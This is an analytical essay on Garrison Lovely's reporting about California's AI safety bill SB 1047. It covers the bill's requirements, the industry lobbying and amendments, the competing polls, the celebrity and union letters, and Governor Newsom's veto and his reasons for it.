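# Garrison Lovely's SB 1047 Reporting and Journalism as a Career in AI Risk

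## The bill and the reporter before the summer of 2024

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who writes about artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. In 2024 he covered the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The state legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Lovely wanted it to become law and said so in print, while also breaking news about who was lobbying for and against it. His coverage is a useful case for studying what journalism can do about the risks of AI, and whether a reporter who takes a side can still be trusted on the facts. Readers can check much of what he wrote because the bill's drafts, committee analyses and vote counts are public.

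He had earlier written about other subjects. The Nation's contributor page, *Garrison Lovely* (2023), lists a September 2023 feature about the consulting firm McKinsey, "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower". In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, the editor Nathan Robinson introduces him as someone who had written for Current Affairs about psychedelic drugs and his own time at McKinsey.

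He also had a history with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took up the danger of AI early. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) wrote that he had given 10 to 20 percent of his income to global health and animal charities, volunteered as a local organiser and worked at a related anti-poverty nonprofit. He had also received a one-off grant from EA Funds for work at New York Focus, a local news outlet. EA Funds takes money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety groups. According to Fortune (2024), Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm helped to write SB 1047. This financial tie is thin, since the grant paid for reporting on New York politics. A sceptical reader might care more about his years in the movement, although Lovely writes that he had regarded its AI wing "with some wariness"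 because so much avoidable suffering was already happening.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account of the fight, traces his interest partly to "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Wiener had already introduced a framework bill, SB 294. Under that bill, as his office described it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, companies would test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond if the tests found dangers.

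In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help a legislator write and promote it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Encode Justice is a youth movement. Economic Security California Action had a different concern, about who would get to use the technology. Its *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) first describes CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and then mentions the safety rules.

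Most of the duties fell on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at market prices. A developer who trained a covered model further came under the same rules if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, had a second test that could cover models below the operation threshold, but the final text dropped it. Lovely described the bill's targets as models more powerful and expensive than any yet known, so by his account it would not have applied to systems then in use.

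The bill uses the term "critical harm" for what Lovely's articles call catastrophic harm. The term covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

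Before training began, the developer would have to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to set out how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, how it would test for that risk, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It would have to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy and show the state's Attorney General the full one on request. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

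The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative of the model under its control. The duty did not cover copies that other people ran on their own machines, which matters for open models because anyone can download their files.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for civil penalties if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders. The August amendments reduced the number of cases in which it could seek penalties before any harm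 occurred.

The whistleblower rules applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Employees were protected even if the dangerous model was too small to be a covered model and the company had broken no law.

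The Assembly committee's analysis stresses what the bill left out: it created no licensing system and banned no model for its size.

The main steps were these:

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces the bill, by the record of FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page that tracks its progress.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it and sends it to the Assembly.
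- 2 July: the Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) records.
- 15 August: the bill advances to the Assembly floor with amendments that industry had sought, according to Tech Policy Press.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate approves the amended version, 30–9, and it goes to Newsom.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it, objecting to the choice of models it covered.

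The two August tallies come from Tech Policy Press. Wiener's office reported slightly different ones at the time, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Under either source's tallies, the bill passed by about three to one.

### The Jacobin cover story

A month before Wiener introduced the bill, Lovely published the argument he would later apply to it. His cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), opens with Google cofounder Larry Page calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely says he spent five months on the piece and drew on interviews and correspondence with three dozen people.

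Much of the story is about a quarrel between two groups of critics. One worries about existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Its best-known members are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The other group, usually called AI ethics, works on harms already under way, such as discriminatory software in lending and criminal justice. Many in this second group told Lovely that talk of extinction overstates what the technology can do and distracts from the people it is hurting now. The first group answered that AI can do harm today and still threaten everyone later. (Lovely also describes a camp of boosters, among them the investor Marc Andreessen, who mainly fear that regulation will slow AI down.)

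Lovely thought that both groups of critics were focused on the wrong opponent, and his story ends by reducing the conflict to "capitalism versus humanity". He argued that companies racing for market share have reason to cut corners whatever their leaders intend, and that investors push them the same way. Google, for example, rushed out its chatbot Bard over the objections of staff after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. That pressure can produce a biased product now and, if the people worried about extinction are right, an uncontrollable one later. Both camps therefore want things that cost the industry money, and sometimes they want the same thing. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher and a critic of the safety community, had called for stronger whistleblower protection, and so had GovAI, a think tank focused on AI safety.

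That last line simplifies the reporting behind it. People who feared that AI could cause human extinction had helped to build the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the fear, with a "critical" role in the decision to start the company. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million. Raji, an AI ethics researcher whom Lovely interviewed, attributed much of the animosity to the safety camp having "way more money and power than the other side".

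After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, objected from the opposite direction, urging safety advocates not to ally with unions and ethics activists. He thought most safety advocates were optimists about technology who would do better to bargain with the industry. SB 1047 gives Lovely some support, since a progressive economic group and an extinction-focused one both sponsored it, though sponsoring the same bill doesn't mean they shared a broader cause.

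### The spending figures

Lovely cited two sums to show how badly the industry outmatched both camps. By one estimate, AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 level. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, had reported roughly $94 million in AI lobbying spending in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 alone. Lovely said he could find no equivalent figure for AI ethics groups.

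The first number is a year's funding for a whole field, and presumably little of it went to lobbying. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million, including $10 million from a National Science Foundation research programme and $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI itself.

The second number almost certainly covers much more than AI. American disclosure forms list the subjects on which an organisation lobbied but give only one total for all of them. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) therefore reports that the exact amount spent on AI is unknown. Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023) counted nearly 140 organisations that mentioned AI in their filings for that same quarter, including the American Medical Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobby on many other subjects.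 OpenAI had not yet registered to lobby. OpenSecrets put the total for all of 2023 at $957 million, and Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* explains that this was spending on all issues by groups that had lobbied on AI.

So the two figures cannot usefully be compared. Multiplying the quarterly lobbying figure by four gives $376 million, more than two and a half times the safety figure, but that ratio would compare corporate lobbying on every subject, from taxes to health care, with researchers' salaries. Other figures support Lovely's broader point better. Public Citizen found that corporations and their allied trade groups had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023, though corporate lobbyists do not necessarily oppose safety rules. Lovely also reports in his story that corporate investment in AI exceeded $600 billion between 2020 and 2022.

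### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

In Jacobin, Lovely quoted people who thought he had the politics of AI risk backwards. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told him that narratives about existential risk were "a play to take all the air out of the room" and so prevent meaningful action in the present. Raji made a milder argument, suggesting that if the technology giants have to be the villain in some way, they would prefer the accusation to be abstract and about the far future.

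Lovely found Raji's version much more plausible. He argued against the stronger version by pointing to the open letter of May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Most of its nearly seven hundred signatories were academics, and no Meta executive signed it, nor did anyone at Amazon or Apple. However, the heads of OpenAI and other leading AI companies did sign, and those companies were the closest to building the kind of AI the letter warned about. Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that the belief that AI could kill everyone was "a very anti-industry" one on its merits, because a company building something that dangerous should face very strict laws.

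By August he had a better argument, which he made in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. The safety community had helped craft SB 1047, and the industry had opposed it fiercely and almost uniformly. He wrote that companies opposed the bill because it applied to disasters far short of extinction, because it exposed them to liability, which no firm wants, and because their leaders sincerely believed their products could be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten later also argued that the fight had shown that people worried about extinction were willing to stand up to big technology companies.

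Most AI companies fought the bill, with xAI and eventually Anthropic as exceptions. Their opposition is a good answer to the crudest form of the charge, that companies were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that suited them. If that were true, they should have welcomed a bill that people who feared extinction had helped write.

It is a weaker answer to Myers West and Raji, who were talking about where public attention goes. A company can be comfortable with a conversation about the distant future and still resist a law with penalties. Altman's record in 2023, as Lovely reported it, seems to fit this pattern. Altman asked Congress for regulation in May, lobbied in Europe and briefly threatened to pull out of the EU if its rules became too onerous, and by November was saying that current models needed no heavy regulation. Lovely's point about liability also weakens his argument. If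 the companies objected to liability itself, they would presumably have fought just as hard against a bill that imposed it for biased lending software, and their opposition to SB 1047 is then little evidence of whether talk of extinction suits them.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed some of its reporting duties only on models larger than any yet trained. Myers West also criticized such thresholds, calling them a "massive carveout", and her complaint applies to SB 1047 as well because the bill set a similar threshold.

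To settle the matter, one would need to know whether rules on present harms suffered while legislators argued about catastrophe. Lovely wrote that he could not see how SB 1047 hurt such rules, except by using up political capital, and that many of its opponents praised other bills aimed at immediate harms. Newsom signed several narrower AI bills that season, including one against deepfakes. There is therefore little sign that the debate crowded out such rules in California in 2024, though companies may have praised the narrower bills because those bills required less of them.

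## August 2024: who opposed the bill and how

Lovely published three pieces about SB 1047 in the second half of August, as the bill approached its final votes. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) appeared first, in The Nation on August 15. In it, he accused AI companies of asking for regulation in general and then fighting it as soon as a legislature tried to pass some. He had spoken or corresponded with Wiener, leaders of two of the sponsoring groups, lobbyists and a researcher at a top AI company, and he compared opponents' claims with the bill's text.

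None of the major AI companies supported the bill at that point. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing models this way because they would fear being held liable for what other people did with them.

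OpenAI at first took no public position. Then a spokeswoman told the New York Times that serious AI risks were national security issues for the federal government to regulate, and The Nation updated Lovely's article to say so. A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Lovely responded to calls for a federal law by saying that Republicans had promised to block one.

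A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. The Markup mentions lengthy letters to lawmakers from Microsoft, Google and Meta, so Microsoft was at least taking an active interest. Much of this was already public, but Lovely's reporting added the lobbyist's remark and a message from the researcher, who wrote that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill. That is one unnamed person's impression, but it suggests that some employees didn't share their employers' view.

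### The charge that a16z "brazenly lied"

Lovely's harshest criticism was of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z. He wrote that its founders and partners in its portfolio had "brazenly lied" about the bill in open letters and in the press. The firm had already defended itself in a fourteen-page letter about the bill's text at the time, which its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent to Wiener on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

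Lovely first attacked the false claim that developers would have to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm". The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and expressly did not require full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy, who did not repeat the claim, complained that nobody could tell what "reasonable assurance" meant and that company officers would have to sign their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. This complaint is fairer, because officers would be swearing to judgements about what a new technology might do. But a mistaken judgement is not perjury, because California convicts only people who knowingly state something false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains. Ramaswamy accepted that the offence requires wilfulness.

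a16z had a better case on open-source models than Lovely allowed. The firm argued that the duty to be able to shut a model down would kill open-source AI, because nobody can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. Lovely replied that Wiener had never meant the duty to cover such models and had amended the bill to make that clear. But the amendment was muddled. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's June summary, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so only the derivatives had to be under the developer's control. Ramaswamy pointed this out two weeks before Lovely's article appeared. Brookings rejected most of the opponents' claims but called this one ambiguous, because the bill also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, which would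 have exempted downloaded copies. The final amendments limited the shutdown duty to covered models controlled by the developer.

The firm's claim about start-ups was mostly wrong. It said it was defending "little tech", but the bill's $100 million threshold excluded small developers. Ramaswamy replied that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not a company's total funding. He also wrote that at least three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, exceeded the bill's lower threshold, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning, the further training of a model the bill already covered.

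Andreessen Horowitz made two better arguments about small companies. The fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, so it could have covered smaller firms as computing became cheaper. Start-ups that build on another company's model might also lose access to it if a court ordered a shutdown.

Lovely was therefore right about certification, largely right about start-ups and too quick to dismiss the open-source objection. His evidence supports Brookings's milder word, "misrepresentations", but doesn't establish that people lied, because he offered no document or witness to show that they knew their claims were false. The certification claim comes closest to a lie, since a sentence in the bill contradicted it.

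Opponents also warned that companies would leave California. Lovely answered that the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. Ramaswamy disputed this, arguing that the bill contained no such provision and that state laws normally don't apply outside the state. Opponents could also point to Europe, where Meta had recently withheld an AI model because of the EU's rules. Later that month, researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that the idea that companies would leave was nonsense.

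### Fei-Fei Li's article

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", came out against the bill on 6 August in a Fortune opinion article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024). She argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, that a "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models, and that universities would lose access to models they needed for research and teaching. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

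Lovely reported that a16z had recently invested in Li's own AI start-up, which he described as worth a billion dollars. Neither the article nor Fortune's note about its author mentions the start-up or the investor. Fortune should have told its readers, because a16z was leading the campaign against the bill. (When Fortune (2024) covered the veto in September, it did mention the company, World Labs, and the $230 million it had raised.)

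The investment does not show that Li was wrong, or that she would have thought otherwise without it. Lovely wrote that she was "parroting" a16z, but he also mentioned a letter from University of California academics that made the same claim about the kill switch. That claim rested on the ambiguous wording. Her other arguments were weaker. The writer Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei,* that developers would not have to predict every use of a model, only put reasonable safeguards in place against a few specific and severe harms. Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but worried that they would cross it if governments began to fund universities on the scale of the large companies.

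### The August amendments and Anthropic

The bill left the Assembly's Appropriations Committee with many amendments on the day The Nation published Lovely's article. The next day, Lovely reported in Obsolete that supporters had weakened the bill because they feared a veto and hoped to soften the industry's opposition.

They hoped above all to win over Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, with a reputation for caution. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bill premature and said that the industry should first reach a consensus on safety policies, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). On 23 July the company took a position it called "support if amended". In a letter to the Assembly, it said that it did not support the current bill but would if legislators made every change it proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

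Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer for breaking safety rules before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which rules would work. Its own safety policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Officials who had never built such models might do worse. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans. The state would step in before any harm only if a company failed to do so, lied about its plan or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

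The letter added that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". Lovely quoted Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, who called that line "jaw-dropping". A mass-casualty event would also endanger many people outside the company.

Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The most important were these:

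- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Courts already use the new standard in negligence cases.
- The bill no longer created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. An existing state agency took over its main tasks.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- The penalty of perjury disappeared.
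- The fine-tuning threshold gained its minimum cost of $10 million.

Observers disagreed about how much the enforcement change mattered. Brookings thought it greatly reduced the bill's protection. Lovely thought it weakened the bill less than it seemed to, and quoted Cohen's prediction that lawyers would scare most companies into complying anyway. The Attorney General could still seek a court order enforcing the bill before any harm occurred. Obsolete reported that the amendments had widened this power, while Calvin described the change as bringing the bill closer to existing California law.

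Lovely wrote that Anthropic appeared to have got most of what it wanted, but Amodei told Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). The bill still gave developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, where Anthropic had asked for 15 days. It also kept broader whistleblower protections than Anthropic wanted and required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

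Even so, Amodei judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. He most valued the requirement that every large developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, since at the time nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so Lovely's later description of the letter as just short of an endorsement is accurate. Anthropic still had reservations about SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, and criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

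The amendments changed a few other people's minds. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now called it "very reasonable". Lovely predicted that no other major AI company would support the bill. Ten days later, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, came out in support of it.

Most opponents still opposed the bill after the amendments because they objected to its basic approach. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that supporters had made the amendments in good faith, but argued that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made this argument in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). He said a developer might run all the proper tests and still be liable after someone else modified the model and caused harm,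 and compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that somebody might turn into something dangerous.

Anthropic had answered a version of this in July. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which had no way to prevent it. An AI developer can help prevent an attack by training its model to refuse. This reply works well for models that stay on the developer's own servers. It works less well for open models, because users can remove the safeguards from leading ones in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings. A jury might then decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was itself careless. The bill did not ban open models, but it could have discouraged companies from releasing the most capable ones. Whether that counts for or against the bill depends on how dangerous one expects those models to be.

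### The letter from Congress and the donations

Also on 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter. She and two other signers, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley. The members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They thought that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as disinformation and deepfakes, and that developers could not reasonably control what other people did with open models. Lofgren had made most of these points to Wiener a week earlier, in a letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

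In Obsolete, Lovely dismissed the members' letter as industry talking points "repackaged under congressional letterhead". Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a fuller answer in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi argued there that waiting for perfect information about a risk is no way to reduce it, and that leading companies had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing. Gandhi also corrected the members' claim that the bill would make developers follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill contained no such requirement, and the federal standards institute had published guidance in July.

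After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker that the bill was better but still lacked a basis in evidence. They argued that the government would do better to control the physical tools for making weapons, because Californians could download an open model released in another state. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

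Lovely examined the funding of the three Silicon Valley members in a 28 August article for The American Prospect. Using OpenSecrets data on the top 20 contributors over each member's career, he counted more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors. Another $1.5 million came from software companies that belonged to trade groups opposing the bill. The total of $4.2 million was nearly half of what the three had received from their top contributors. Google was the largest source, with almost $1 million, and Lofgren's daughter worked on its legal team.

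Lovely noted that the figures include gifts from the companies' employees. That matters a good deal in Silicon Valley, where many voters work in technology and would presumably give to their local representative whatever she thought of SB 1047. The totals cover whole careers, so they include gifts made long before the bill existed. Trade group membership is also a poor guide to a company's views. Anthropic came close to supporting the bill even though it belonged to TechNet, which opposed it.

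Donations like these are a reason to examine a politician's arguments more closely, but they cannot show why the politician holds those views, because donors also give to people who already agree with them. Comparable figures for the other five signers and for California Democrats who stayed out of the debate would have helped, but Lovely gave none. If members with similar funding had mostly kept quiet, money would explain less. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed instead to their record, which included helping to write a federal AI law and defending California's privacy laws against industry opposition.

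Lovely made a similar case about Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who came out against the bill on 16 August. Her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at the end of 2023. Shares are a more direct interest than donations, though it is hard to say how much the bill would have affected their price.

His reporting on lobbyists is better evidence about the campaign because it concerns this bill. He cited a Fast Company report that a16z had hired Jason Kinney to press for a veto. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday party in breach of the state's Covid rules. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, had hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor.

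### The polls

The American Prospect article began with a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group opposed to the bill, was promoting just before the final votes. More voters in the poll were against the bill than for it. Politico's California newsletter reported the result, and Lovely obtained the full questions, which the Chamber had not yet published.

Respondents heard that the bill would create a new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also heard that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would drive investment and jobs out of the state. The question included no argument for the bill. Of those polled, 28 percent then supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

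Wiener called the Chamber's poll a push poll, a survey worded to produce a desired result instead of measuring opinion. The Chamber replied that the poll's language came directly from the bill. That is partly true of the fines, which could run to tens of millions of dollars, but no small start-up trains models expensive enough to incur them.

The supporters' polls leaned the other way. Most came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank whose stated mission is to show that the public wants AI regulation. In AIPI's *New Poll*, a July survey of 1,000 California voters, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The first question in AIPI's late August poll described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". The question mentioned no costs, and few people would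 object to a law described that way.

Lovely printed both questions and called AIPI "a pro-regulation polling shop", so readers could judge for themselves. He had been less careful in The Nation, where he cited "multiple statewide polls" without saying who had paid for them. All three polls at that point came from AIPI or a sponsor of the bill. The Prospect also corrected its article, which had wrongly suggested that an a16z partner had seen the Chamber's data early.

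In September AIPI wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed the bill. The question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the poll, 62 percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

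| Poll (2024) | Who commissioned or designed it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a sponsor of the bill | 77% | not reported |
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | not reported |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% | not reported |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

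Pollsters had to explain the bill before asking about it, so the answers are reactions to a short description more than settled opinions. Even in the September poll, the margin depended on the question. One question, which an opponent of the bill had helped write, named prominent people on each side and warned that vague rules could hurt start-ups. On that question, 48 percent still sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. Lovely was probably right in August that the bill was popular, but the polls he had then were weak evidence for it.

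## September 2024: the push for a signature, the veto and its explanations

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047. While the decision was pending, Lovely wrote two news stories for the technology site The Verge about people who wanted Newsom to sign, *One of California’s most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* (2024) and *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

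### The union and celebrity letters

For the first story, on 11 September, Lovely obtained three unpublished letters to Newsom. One came from SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union with about 160,000 members that had gone on strike in 2023 partly over studios' use of AI. The others came from the National Organization for Women (NOW), the country's largest feminist group, and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

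None of the three groups had an obvious stake in a bill about cyberattacks and biological weapons. SAG-AFTRA's members worried about companies copying their faces and voices, and NOW had campaigned against deepfake pornography. Lovely pointed out this mismatch and suggested the groups saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told him she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account. The letters are good evidence of how broad the bill's support had become, but they add little to the case that AI is dangerous, because NOW and Fund Her relied on warnings from researchers who already backed the bill.

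The story originally named Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, as a supporter of the bill. LeCun opposed it, and The Verge published a correction. The mistake, which happened to favour Lovely's side, was odd because LeCun had criticised the bill in public and worked for a company that was fighting it. Lovely also writes in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* that another of his stories, published two days earlier, had set off a quarrel between LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill.

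The second story, on 24 September, reported an open letter to Newsom from more than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and the director J.J. Abrams. SAG-AFTRA's president and 12 members of its national board also signed. Several signers had helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. According to Lovely, the union had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its own industry.

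One anonymous person in touch with the celebrities supplied much of the story's detail. This person said that one of the signers had written the letter, which Lovely took as a sign of "genuine enthusiasm". Some of the celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them". A week earlier he had gone to the union's headquarters to sign two bills on digital copies of performers, and they suspected he had done so to make a veto easier to accept, though other celebrities still trusted him.

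Dean Ball described the campaign differently. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, and that many of them simply disliked AI. Both accounts could be true, since a campaign group can gather signatures for a letter that an actor wrote. But Lovely's story did not mention Encode Justice, and readers would have wanted to know about any part it had played. Lovely did include some evidence for Ball's second point by quoting the comedian Adam Conover, who dismissed most talk of a robot uprising as "fluff" but supported the bill because he distrusted the industry's billionaires.

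Lovely also reported what Newsom had said about the bill a week earlier at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Newsom worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, and about losing California's lead in AI. He asked which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything". Lovely concluded that Newsom seemed to be leaning towards a veto.

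Both Verge stories are calmer than Lovely's magazine articles. They accuse nobody of lying, they summarise the opponents' main arguments, and the second gives Newsom's doubts several paragraphs. Some opinion still comes through, as when Lovely writes that the industry was "freaking out" or that Newsom had not shown the same "backbone" with big technology companies as with oil and fast food. His sourcing was more one-sided than his tone, since he interviewed supporters for both stories but took the opponents' views from letters, statements and Newsom's appearance on stage. He had not softened his view of the opposition, since between the two stories he co-wrote "Lies and deception", an article about a16z's campaign, for the newsletter Transformer. The difference in tone probably has more to do with what each outlet wanted.

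### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security".

In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, published in Jacobin the next day, Lovely asked why the state should regulate neither large nor small models if both could be risky. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view, because opponents had spent months demanding that the bill spare small developers. These replies are strong, because a state can begin with the largest models and extend its rules later, and Newsom did not propose any rules for the small ones.

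Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, including whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. NetChoice and other opponents had made much the same argument when they asked the state to regulate misuse instead of development. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a post by a filmmaker who interviewed people on both sides, lists this argument among the valid criticisms of the bill.

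Rules on how AI is used make sense for software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, because employers and hospitals can be expected to obey them. They work less well against the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten argued that terrorists who adapt a model to build a weapon will not comply with California's rules on its use. The developer may therefore be the only party the state can regulate.

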